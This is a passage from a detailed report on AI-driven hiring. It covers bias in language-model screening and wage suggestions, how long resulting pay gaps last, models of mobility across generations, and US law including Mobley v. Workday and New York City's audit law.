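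Whether a hiring score is pass-or-fail or continuous also matters in this model. If the employer sees only whether each worker passed a test, A wins every tie, so the employer tries B first only when B passes and A fails. For two almost equal workers, this happens at most a quarter of the time, even with a nearly perfect test. A continuous score produces few ties, so B can come first almost half the time. A yes-or-no answer from a language model could therefore preserve a slight preference that a detailed score would mostly remove, provided the detailed score is unbiased.

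Hiding which group each worker belongs to would make their prospects equal at almost no cost to the employer, but a language model may infer the group from other parts of an application.

The model concerns people without a track record, so it applies poorly to the age penalty that Bone and colleagues found against workers in their forties and fifties. It fits the disability penalty better, since Wang and colleagues found a larger penalty for candidates with no work experience. The process it describes could also turn the slight preference for women in many recent hiring scores into a larger advantage. But the model doesn't account for people proving their ability in another job, which would reduce their disadvantage. It is also less suitable for jobs such as call-centre work, where employers measure performance continuously.

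### Evidence from deployed systems

Wu and colleagues used a game, Li and colleagues tested their algorithms on old records, and the other results come from formal models. None of these studies observed a language model screening applicants for a real employer, so how far the findings apply depends on which of their assumptions hold in practice.

Employers lack performance data on the people they reject. Pymetrics trained its classifiers on data from its clients' current employees, so the classifiers had no examples of rejected applicants who would have done well.

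The hiring game also assumes that a model learns the results of its earlier choices. A general-purpose language model doesn't do this automatically, because its developer has finished training it and a new request doesn't include how well the last person it recommended did. An employer's results therefore can't give the model a new bias or correct an old one, unless a vendor retrains it on hiring outcomes or gives it a record of its past recommendations.

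Even a model that never changes can affect its own later scores through applicants' résumés. Someone it wrongly rejects this year may have less experience to list next year, and Wang and colleagues found that post-training increases the weight models give to experience, so a second rejection could look justified. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same applicants through several rounds of screening and randomly accept some of them in the first round.

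The effect on training is harder to establish, because workers must first notice that their chances are worse, and applicants rarely see their hiring scores. Researchers could survey applicants about how likely they think they are to pass an AI screener, then survey them again later to check whether those who expected worse treatment had trained less.

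## How long the effect lasts, in a career and across generations

In the earlier example of biased wage suggestions, women with salaries of about $80,000 lost an average of $320 a year. Over a 40-year career, that gap could total about $4,000 or $24,100, depending on how much of it persists from one year to the next.

### Adding up a $320 gap

Suppose everyone's pay rises by 3% a year, and let p be the share of the percentage gap that remains from one year to the next. The total loss is then

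320 × [1 + 1.03p + (1.03p)² + … + (1.03p)³⁹]

If the gap stays at 0.4% of pay, p is 1 and the sum is

320 × (1.03⁴⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.03 = 320 × 75.40 ≈ $24,100

If the gap also shrinks by 10% a year, p is 0.9. Each year's loss is then 0.927 times the one before, and the sum is

320 × (1 − 0.927⁴⁰) ÷ 0.073 = 320 × 13.04 ≈ $4,200

By the end of the career, the yearly loss grows to about $1,010 in the first case and falls to $17 in the second. Both totals are undiscounted. Discounting future income at 3% would reduce them to $12,800 and about $3,200.

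Even $24,100 is only 0.4% of the roughly $6 million the worker would earn in 40 years. But the women whom biased suggestions affected would lose twice as much, about $48,300 or $8,300.

Biased advice can also reopen a pay gap that has faded. If the gap shrinks by 10% a year but returns to the full 0.4% every five years, for instance at each job change, the total loss over a career is about $19,600, nearly as much as if the gap never faded.

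### Raises, promotions and outside offers

Equal percentage raises preserve a percentage gap. If a man earns $80,000, a woman in the same job earns $78,400 and both get a 3% raise each year, she will always earn 2% less. If both get a $2,400 raise each year instead, the gap stays at $1,600 and slowly shrinks as a share of their pay.

A promotion can remove the gap if the new grade has a fixed salary, but not if the employer adds 15% to each person's previous salary. An outside offer can also remove it. If another company offers both workers $90,000, their employer has to match the offer or lose them. But this doesn't help a woman who never gets the offer because a model gave her a low hiring score. And a worker who bases her next salary request on her current pay keeps the gap when she changes jobs.

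Young workers have many chances to close such a gap. In their first ten years of work, they have seven employers on average and their wages rise by about 60%, according to *The Persistent Effects of Initial Labor Market Conditions for Young Adults* (von Wachter, 2020).

Evidence from Italy suggests that pay after a job change depends much more on the new employer than on the old one. Di Addario, Kline and colleagues separated their effects on the wages of newly hired workers in *It Ain't Where You're From, It's Where You're At*. The effects of the new employer varied more than 13 times as much as those of the previous one. Differences between the employers that men and women joined also explained most of the gender gap in hiring wages at the start of their careers.

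This is indirect evidence about biased wage suggestions, because the study measured which employer people had left, not whether that employer had underpaid them. It suggests that a low hiring score could cost someone more than a low wage suggestion, if the score keeps them out of the highest-paying companies.

### People who start work in a recession

Recessions provide better evidence on how long the effect lasts, because people who finish their education during one get a bad start for reasons unrelated to their ability. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2018) compares people who entered the US labour market in different states and years between 1976 and 2015. It also checks that the results did not come from people moving to another state or staying in education to avoid a recession.

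Starting work in a moderate recession, which raises unemployment by three percentage points, cost people about 60% of a year's earnings in total. Each point of unemployment lowered initial earnings by 3.8%, so three points lowered them by 11.4%. If that loss shrinks in a straight line to nothing over ten years, it adds up to

11.4% + 10.3% + 9.1% + … + 1.1% ≈ 63% of a year's earnings

which is close to the researchers' estimate. A loss that shrinks by 15% a year gives nearly the same total over the ten years. At that rate, the $320 gap would cost about $2,600 over a career.

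People with fewer advantages recovered more slowly. In von Wachter's review, the effect was about twice as large for high school graduates as for college graduates, and it lasted longer. Nonwhite entrants also lost more than white entrants, mostly because they worked fewer weeks in their first four years. The lasting effect on hourly wages was similar for both groups. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadian college graduates whose college and subject predicted high earnings had only short-term losses, but those with the lowest predicted earnings could lose income permanently.

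The Canadian graduates recovered partly by changing jobs more often than usual. For about five years they moved to better employers, and after that their pay kept catching up while they stayed at the same company.

Studies of other shocks give both shorter and longer estimates. German apprentices who lost their jobs at the end of their training earned less for about five years. By contrast, Stanford MBA graduates who started their careers in a bad year were permanently less likely to work in investment banking, and economists who finished their PhDs in a bad year were permanently less likely to work at a university. A hiring score that diverts someone into a different occupation could therefore affect them for much longer than one that only delays them in getting a job.

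The losses may also return. People who graduated in the recession of the early 1980s fell behind again after about 15 years, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that recession graduates earned less in midlife while working more. A single early pay gap is unlikely to persist in full for 40 years, but a study that ended after ten years could miss part of the loss.

### Falling callbacks during unemployment

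A low hiring score can also lengthen a period of unemployment, which employers may then count against the applicant. For *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions* (2013), Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to 3,000 job advertisements in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly varied how long the applicants had been out of work, from 1 to 36 months. The callback rate fell from about 7% after one month to 4% after eight months, then levelled off.

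A modest bias could push more people past that point. If most unemployed applicants had a 20% chance of finding a job each month, but equally qualified people whom a model marks down had an 18% chance, 16.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second would still be looking after eight months. The second group would search for about half a month longer on average and, at a salary of $80,000, lose about $3,700 in pay. That is almost six times the $640 annual gap for women affected by biased wage suggestions, not counting the effect of any further fall in callbacks.

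When callbacks fall, the chance of finding work doesn't necessarily fall as much. Jarosch and Pilossoph (2019), in *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, estimate that the fall in callbacks as unemployment lengthens has only modest effects on finding work, because most of the lost interviews would have ended in rejection. Swiss records of more than 600,000 applications by 15,000 job seekers, analyzed in *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job*, fit this explanation. Interviews became rarer the longer people were unemployed, but a larger share led to offers.

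The Swiss study attributes 55% of the fall in job finding to the length of unemployment itself. The other 45% arises because the people most able to find work leave unemployment first. In *Whom Do Employers Want?*, Farber, Herbst and colleagues found that a year out of work lowered callbacks, but they could not reconcile the conflicting results of earlier experiments. Cederlof and Roman (2025) still describe the size of the effect as an open question.

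### How a biased score differs from a recession

The $320 gap is a loss of 0.4%, which is tiny compared with the losses in a recession. New workers lose 3.8% for each point that unemployment rises, so a rise of a tenth of a point would cause about the same loss. The gap could fade faster than a large loss, since one ordinary job change might remove it.

In other ways a biased score could do more lasting harm. Employers seem to make allowances for a bad economy. Kroft and colleagues found that long unemployment reduced callbacks less where the labour market was weak, probably because it was weaker evidence about the applicant's ability. Employers don't make that allowance for someone whom a biased model rejects in a good year.

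Recessions also end, so people who started work in one later apply to better companies in a normal labour market. A biased model would still be in use at some of those companies, and if several of them used the same model, it could block several of these moves. Job changes might then close the gap more slowly than they do after a recession.

But the bias may change during a career. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the racial gap changed direction between OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 models. If the favoured group keeps changing, some of the errors will cancel out over a person's working life. Bone and colleagues found a preference for younger candidates in all ten of their models, so that bias is less likely to cancel out. A 55-year-old also may not have ten working years left to recover.

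### Signs of family background

A bias can change the mobility slope only if it tracks parents' income. Employers rarely ask about parents' income, but a model can pick up clues to it.

A degree from a famous university raised ChatGPT's salary suggestions in Geiger and colleagues' audit. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that progress on gender and racial bias had not extended to bias based on educational background. Dialect, which strongly affected the answers of Törnberg's models, depends partly on where and with whom someone grew up. A referral from a current employee often reflects whom an applicant's family and friends know. The quality of a cover letter may depend on whether the applicant could pay for help.

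Clues such as an applicant's university can also reflect real skills, since a good university may teach things that employers need. Researchers could measure the bias by comparing the hiring scores of applications that have the same exam results and work samples but list different universities.

### When models prefer AI-written applications

Access to AI writing tools is a newer factor that may affect how hiring models rate applicants. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 human-written résumés from before these tools became common and had several language models produce their own versions. When the models compared versions of the same résumé, they tended to prefer their own to the human one, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias was between 67% and 82% for the major models.

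The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. If 10% of people with human-written résumés made the shortlist, 12.3% to 16% of those using the employer's model would. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own résumés to those by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but those two models did not consistently prefer their own to other models'.

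Pagan and colleagues tested what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications from 1 to 10. Two of the eleven, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, were small models that people can run for free on a laptop. All nine scoring models gave the small models' letters lower scores.

The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the candidate's CV. The largest average advantage for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. To test whether such differences could change who gets an interview, the researchers ranked the candidates by their CVs alone, then gave the top 25 candidates letters written by one model and the bottom 25 letters written by another. When everyone used the same model, ordinary variation in the scores displaced some of the top 25. In the worst case, with Llama-3.1-8B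 writing for the stronger candidates and DeepSeek V3.2 for the weaker ones, an average of 1.8 more lost their places, roughly doubling the number displaced.

Most of the preference seems to come from style. The evaluators favored letters that were easy to read and closely matched the wording of the job advertisement. Applicants who knew this could imitate the style. Real applicants' letters may differ less than those in the experiment, because a computer matched the experiment's candidates to jobs.

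Pagan and colleagues argue that the bias hurts poorer applicants, who are more likely to depend on free, local models. But they did not measure who uses which model, and someone who can't afford a subscription would probably use the free version of a popular chatbot before installing a model on a laptop. Two of the three models whose writing was most successful, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, also come from their developers' cheaper ranges. The disadvantage may be greater for people who don't use AI at all.

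AI could also help people who never learned to write a good application. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which algorithmic writing assistance improved applicants' résumés and increased hiring. But if everyone's letter is good, a letter no longer helps an able applicant stand out. In research on Freelancer.com that Pagan and colleagues cite, widespread AI writing led employers to hire able workers 19% less often. Employers who stop trusting cover letters may rely more on universities and referrals, which could make family background more important.

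### From pay to the mobility slope

Avery and colleagues followed applicants' success in the job market for a year. Neither their study nor the other AI-screening experiments described so far lasted long enough to measure people's lifetime earnings or their children's incomes. Public chatbots have existed only since late 2022, so any estimate of their effect on the next generation has to combine evidence from other sources.

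A rough calculation shows how small the effect of the $320 gap would be. If log incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8, a 1% change in income moves someone in the middle of the distribution by about half a rank. A parent whose income is 0.4% lower then loses 0.2 ranks, and with a mobility slope of 0.3 the child's expected rank falls by

0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 ranks

Even this figure is probably too high, because the slope also reflects other differences between rich and poor families, such as parents' education. A change in income alone would have less effect, and a partner's income would reduce the effect further.

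Repeated rejection could do far more damage. By the same method, if a middle-income parent's lifetime income falls by 30%, the parent drops about 17 ranks and the child's expected rank falls by about 5. Measuring only the average pay gap can therefore miss most of the harm to the next generation if a few people suffer very large losses.

Bias in the children's own job applications has a more direct effect on the slope. If models suggest 4% more for people whose parents are at rank 80 than for equally qualified people whose parents are at rank 20, and half of workers are exposed with a pass-through of 40%, actual pay differs by 0.8%. That is about 0.4 ranks, spread over a difference of 60 ranks between the parents:

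0.4 ÷ 60 ≈ 0.007

The slope rises from 0.300 to 0.307. Raising it to 0.4 would take a difference of six ranks, or about 12% in pay. Biased wage suggestions alone are unlikely to produce a difference that large, but losing access to high-paying employers might.

### How employers pass on advantages through referrals

Employers can also pass an advantage from one generation to the next by hiring through referrals. In *The Role of Referrals in Immobility, Inequality, and Inefficiency in Labor Markets*, Bolte, Immorlica and Jackson (2020) model a labour market in which each retiring worker refers one young person to the employer, usually someone from the worker's own group. A referral gives a young person an extra chance of being hired, and several referrals give that person more bargaining power over pay.

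Suppose there are two groups of equal size, blues and greens, and blues hold 70 of 100 jobs. If each worker makes one referral and 80% of referrals go to the worker's own group, blues receive 62 referrals (56 from blues and 6 from greens) and greens receive 38. If referrals alone decided who got the jobs, the gap between the groups would fall from 40 jobs to 24 in the next generation and to about 14 in the one after. If everyone referred only their own group, the gap would stay at 40.

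In the full model, employers also hire from a pool of open applicants. That pool contains people who had a referral and were rejected, which lowers its average quality. Employers who can't distinguish these people from applicants who never had a referral will undervalue the applicants without one. Equal access to referrals can raise productivity as well as mobility, because employers get reliable information about more people.

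Bolte and colleagues also cite evidence that connections matter in practice. Places with more income inequality tend to have less mobility, but this link was no longer significant in US data after Chetty and colleagues accounted for friendships between people with high and low incomes. The result is a correlation, and friends can help in ways other than finding someone a job.

A language model could make referrals less important by finding good candidates among thousands of open applications. It could also make them more important if it rewards experience that people first got through a referral.

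### Scarce opportunities over many generations

Heidari and Kleinberg (2021), in *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, ask who should get scarce opportunities if a society's only goal is to maximize the number of successes over time. Their main example is university places, but a good first job would work the same way. The basic model has five parts.

1. Each person has an ability, a, between 0 and 1. Ability has the same even spread in disadvantaged and advantaged families.
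2. A disadvantaged person who gets an opportunity succeeds with probability σa, and an advantaged person with probability σa + τ. The head start, τ, improves real performance.
3. Only a share α of the population can have an opportunity.
4. A disadvantaged person who succeeds becomes advantaged, and so does that person's child.
5. A success t generations from now counts γᵗ times as much as one today, where γ is between 0 and 1.

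In an example with σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.3, 1,000 people, half of them disadvantaged, compete for 200 opportunities. If society picks the people most likely to succeed, all 200 opportunities go to the advantaged. The least able person it picks has an ability of 0.6 and a 66% chance of success, while the most able disadvantaged person has an ability of almost 1 but a 60% chance.

Giving that disadvantaged person the last place would cost 0.06 successes in the present generation. But it could also create another advantaged family. That family's child would have a 40% chance of being able enough to get an opportunity and would then be, on average, 12 percentage points more likely to succeed than the person who would otherwise have had it. The expected gain per generation, including the 60% chance that the parent succeeds, is

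0.6 × 0.4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.029

The gain recurs in every later generation, so its total value is 0.029 × γ ÷ (1 − γ). If γ = 0.5, the total is 0.029, which is less than the immediate cost of 0.06, so the advantaged person should get the place. If γ = 0.8, the total is 0.115, which is more than the cost, so the disadvantaged person should get it.

Heidari and Kleinberg prove that there is a tipping point. The best policy sets a lower bar for disadvantaged people whenever their share of the population is above

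1 − (ασ ÷ 2τ) × [1 + √(1 + 2τγ ÷ (1 − γ))]

or above 0 or 1 − α if the formula gives a value outside that range. With the same σ and τ as before, the results are:

| Share who get an opportunity (α) | Weight on the next generation (γ) | Favour disadvantaged people if their share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 43% |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 9% |

If the tipping point is above zero, the lower bar is temporary and ends once enough families have moved up. It becomes permanent when society is patient enough or opportunities are plentiful enough. A very large head start weakens the case for the lower bar, since choosing a disadvantaged person then means giving up too many successes today. The policy never selects a disadvantaged person over an advantaged person with more ability.

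An employer has little reason to follow this policy voluntarily. If a generation lasts 30 years, γ = 0.8 corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.75% a year and γ = 0.5 to about 2.3%. A company that discounts at 8% a year would give the next generation a weight of 0.1, and most of the people who benefit would work for someone else. A perfectly accurate hiring score could therefore serve each employer well and still keep talented people from poor families out.

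The model assumes that society knows everyone's ability and that there is only one kind of opportunity, whose value never changes. It omits discrimination by race or gender, and parents' decisions about how much to invest in their children. In a version where advantaged families lose their status more easily, society has to keep favouring disadvantaged people just to preserve its gains. Heidari and Kleinberg warn against basing policy on the model alone.

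### Real advantages and apparent ones

Short-sighted selection doesn't always preserve inequality. In *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations*, Acharya, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2022) study a university or employer that cares only about its current applicants. The institution sees a score that mixes talent with family wealth, for example because richer applicants can pay for coaching. In their model, talent has the same distribution in every group, and the share of a group that is selected determines the average wealth of its next generation.

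If the institution wants only talent, it adjusts each score for the average wealth of the applicant's group, so it selects the same share of every group and the wealth gap disappears. If it also values wealth, for instance as "culture fit", the gap can become permanent. With equal weight on talent and wealth, and one set of values for the other parameters, a group whose average wealth starts just below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 falls to about 0.03, while a group that starts just above 0.5 rises to about 0.97.

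The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what family wealth does. Acharya and colleagues assume that it raises an applicant's score without making the applicant more talented, so an employer looking for talent has a reason to correct for it. Heidari and Kleinberg assume that it makes people more likely to succeed, which gives an employer that wants the best results today a reason to reward it. Both effects occur in hiring. A better chatbot improves an applicant's cover letter but not their work, while a better school may improve both the letter and the work.

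## The law on automated hiring

The United States has no federal law specifically on automated hiring, so rejected applicants rely on older discrimination laws. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act protects disabled people.

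None of the three laws covers family background. An employer can lawfully favour graduates of famous universities, even if this makes children's incomes depend more on their parents', unless the preference also has an unjustified adverse impact on a protected group. The laws apply to pay as well as hiring, but they probably don't cover a chatbot's salary advice to a worker, because no employer has made a decision.

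### What a rejected applicant must prove

In a disparate treatment claim, the applicant must show that the employer intended to discriminate. Written proof of intent is rare, so courts usually infer it in stages. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) lists what the applicant must show first: that they belong to a protected group, were qualified for the job and were rejected, and that either similar people outside the group were treated better or other circumstances were suspicious. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant must show that this reason is a pretext.

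Intent is hard to apply to a language model. A paired audit might prove that a woman's name lowers a score, but the employer may not have known. Even an employer that knows a policy harms one group does not necessarily intend the harm, according to the federal appeals court that covers California. Intent would be much easier to prove if the employer had told the model to prefer men.

A claim of adverse impact, which US courts usually call disparate impact, doesn't require proof of intent. The applicant must identify a specific practice and show that it caused significant harm to a protected group. Under Title VII, the employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicant can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that would meet the employer's needs but that the employer refuses to adopt. In age cases, the employer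 only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

The screener described in the first section would expose an employer to such a claim, because it deducted ten points for a year out of work and so advanced fewer women. The employer would have to show that the deduction helped identify better workers. An employer that scored applicants with a general chatbot could struggle to show this, because the chatbot's developers did not build it to measure job performance.

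### Men and White applicants have the same protection

Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, sued the Ohio Department of Youth Services after it gave a promotion she wanted to a lesbian woman and her current job to a gay man. The lower courts required members of majority groups to provide extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority, and they rejected her claim because she had not done so. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously struck down that requirement in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Title VII protects "any individual", so the same standard of proof applies to everyone. The Court did not decide whether the department had discriminated against Ames.

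The *Ames* ruling matters for language models because many recent ones slightly favour women and Black applicants. If an employer's real decisions matched those of Claude 3 Haiku in Gao and colleagues' audit, a rejected man could point to an impact ratio of about 0.79. *Ames* was a disparate treatment case, but Title VII's adverse impact provision also refers to race and sex without singling out any group for protection.

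An employer can't simply correct such a gap by adding points. Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, because of race or sex. Adding five points to every application with a woman's name, as the employer in the first section did, would probably break this rule, even though it brought the impact ratio close to 1.

Federal disability law gives non-disabled people no claim that an employer favoured someone with a disability. Similarly, the Supreme Court decided in 2004 that the federal age law allows employers to favour older workers over younger ones, so a 25-year-old has no federal age claim against a model that prefers 55-year-olds. The penalty that Bone and colleagues found in all ten of their models falls on the group that the law protects.

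### The federal retreat

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces these laws against private employers, used to support adverse impact claims about hiring software. In April 2024 it filed the *Brief of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as Amicus Curiae* (2024) supporting an applicant who was suing the software company Workday. The brief cited the agency's guidance on AI and adverse impact, which the agency later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

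In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give adverse impact enforcement a low priority. According to the order, adverse impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. An employer worried about its impact ratio has a reason to do that. But Title VII doesn't require equal selection rates if the employer can justify its method, and it also bans racial preferences.

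Applicants can still sue over adverse impact, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But they have lost important help from the EEOC. An adverse impact claim depends on the results of hundreds or thousands of decisions, and a rejected applicant sees only their own. The EEOC can demand the employer's records of those decisions during an investigation, before anyone files a lawsuit.

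### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, brought a major US lawsuit about automated hiring. He graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023, after the agency dismissed his charge, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025).

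Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He also alleges that Workday's tools draw on biased training data and on pymetrics assessments. In January 2024 the court dismissed his first complaint but let him revise it. The law firm Proskauer explains that the complaint had not made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory.

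In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the adverse impact claims in the revised complaint proceed. At that stage a judge has to assume the factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. Lin likened Mobley's record to 100 similar, qualified applicants all failing to get a job at one company.

A long run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than the average offer rate suggests. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports testimony that Workday Recruiting handled over 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row by chance. But someone with a 2% chance of an offer each time would have a 13% chance of 100 straight rejections (0.98¹⁰⁰) without any discrimination.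 To prove adverse impact, the plaintiffs need to compare groups of applicants.

### Whether a vendor can be liable

Workday argued that the discrimination laws don't apply to it because it only sells software. Judge Lin rejected this argument because the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. If a company hands a traditional task such as rejecting applicants to another party, that party can be liable too, and Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reading résumés.

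She tested the argument with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use it unknowingly have not discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were exempt, no one would be liable for intentional discrimination. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by date of birth, because the spreadsheet has no part in deciding whom to hire.

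Lin dismissed two other theories. Mobley had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, since he found the jobs himself, and he had given no facts to suggest that Workday intended to discriminate.

Vendor liability could be especially useful where many employers use the same model. An applicant who sues one employer can challenge only that employer's decisions, even if the same error caused rejections at 20 others. A lawsuit against the vendor can address the error itself, if the plaintiffs can show that it caused rejections across employers.

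### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley's age claim to go forward as a collective action, which others can join by opting in. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were denied an employment recommendation. An applicant was denied a recommendation if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

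The standard for this first step is low, and Lin needed only substantial allegations that the applicants had faced the same policy. She left open whether anything below a "strong" match score counts as a denied recommendation, and noted that Workday could ask her to break up the collective after the two sides exchanged more evidence.

News reports on this dispute often repeat a figure of 1.1 billion rejections. This is Workday's own estimate of all applications that employers rejected while using its software, including those its AI never scored. One person can account for hundreds of these rejections. Just over 15,000 people had joined the case by November 2026.

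### The rulings of 2026

A week before a major deadline, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for six more months. In a January order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) raised serious questions about whether they could adequately represent so many people. The plaintiffs won an important legal point in March, when Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring adverse impact claims, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Some appeals courts elsewhere in the country have agreed with Workday's reading of the law, so whether applicants can bring these claims may depend on where they sue.

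The plaintiffs fared worse in a dispute over evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes an order of 29 May by Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler. Workday did not have to hand over its bias tests, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Beeler also found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and so did not have to produce it, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same AI tools when it hires.

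On 22 June Lin refused to dismiss claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live and seek work in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission, so she did not decide whether such bias exists.

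Workday denies all the claims. It says that its technology considers only job qualifications and that the company tests its products for harm to protected groups (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Since the May order, the plaintiffs can't check those tests.

### The motion to break up the collective

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their race, sex, age and disability claims as a class action, which could cover applicants who never signed up. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the vast majority of the 15,000 people. It also says that two companies built the three features at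 issue, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the available data don't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. This could be a serious gap in an age discrimination case, but it exists partly because the plaintiffs have no access to Workday's bias tests and have to seek applicant data from individual employers.

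Workday also compares employers with and without the AI. The plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 that had not, so the software may not be the cause. But this comparison can easily miss an effect when nearly every application fails. If a tool halved someone's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, one application to each of the 112 employers would produce about one interview instead of two.

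Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their claims individually, which few could afford. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The vendor can arrange the audit, but the employer must make sure it has been done. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell applicants who live in the city that the tool will be used and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

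The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio in the usual way. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants

The median can be a poor substitute for the employer's real cut-off. Suppose two groups of equal size have bell-shaped scores, and one group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 45% of that group and 55% of the other score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, it selects 7.8% of the lower-scoring group and 12.2% of the other, so the real impact ratio is 0.64.

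The rules also let auditors pool different jobs, and even different employers. As in the pymetrics data, this can hide a failure in one job. For example, an audit could combine these results:

| Job | Women advanced | Men advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 1.00 |
| Data analyst | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.50 |
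| Both jobs | 220 of 500 (44%) | 220 of 500 (44%) | 1.00 |

The published audit would show perfect equality, although women are half as likely as men to advance in what is probably the better-paid job.

The law has other gaps. It sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It doesn't require audits for age or disability, where recent models show some of their more consistent penalties. It also applies only when the tool's output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, so an employer can skip the audit by deciding that its recruiters have the final say. In Wilson and colleagues' laboratory experiment, people with the final say followed a moderately biased model almost completely.

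### What the comptroller found

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its automated hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in that time. The city's helpline also misdirected most of the auditors' test calls about automated hiring. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

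An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no covered tool, or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. It can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used a hiring tool for a year without an audit could therefore be fined about $546,500. But if the city caught only one offender in 100, the expected fine would be about $5,500, which might be less than the price of an audit.

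### Connecticut, Colorado, Illinois and California

Four states have rules that cover automated hiring:

| State | Main rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights regulations apply discrimination law to automated decisions | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois | HB 3773 bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
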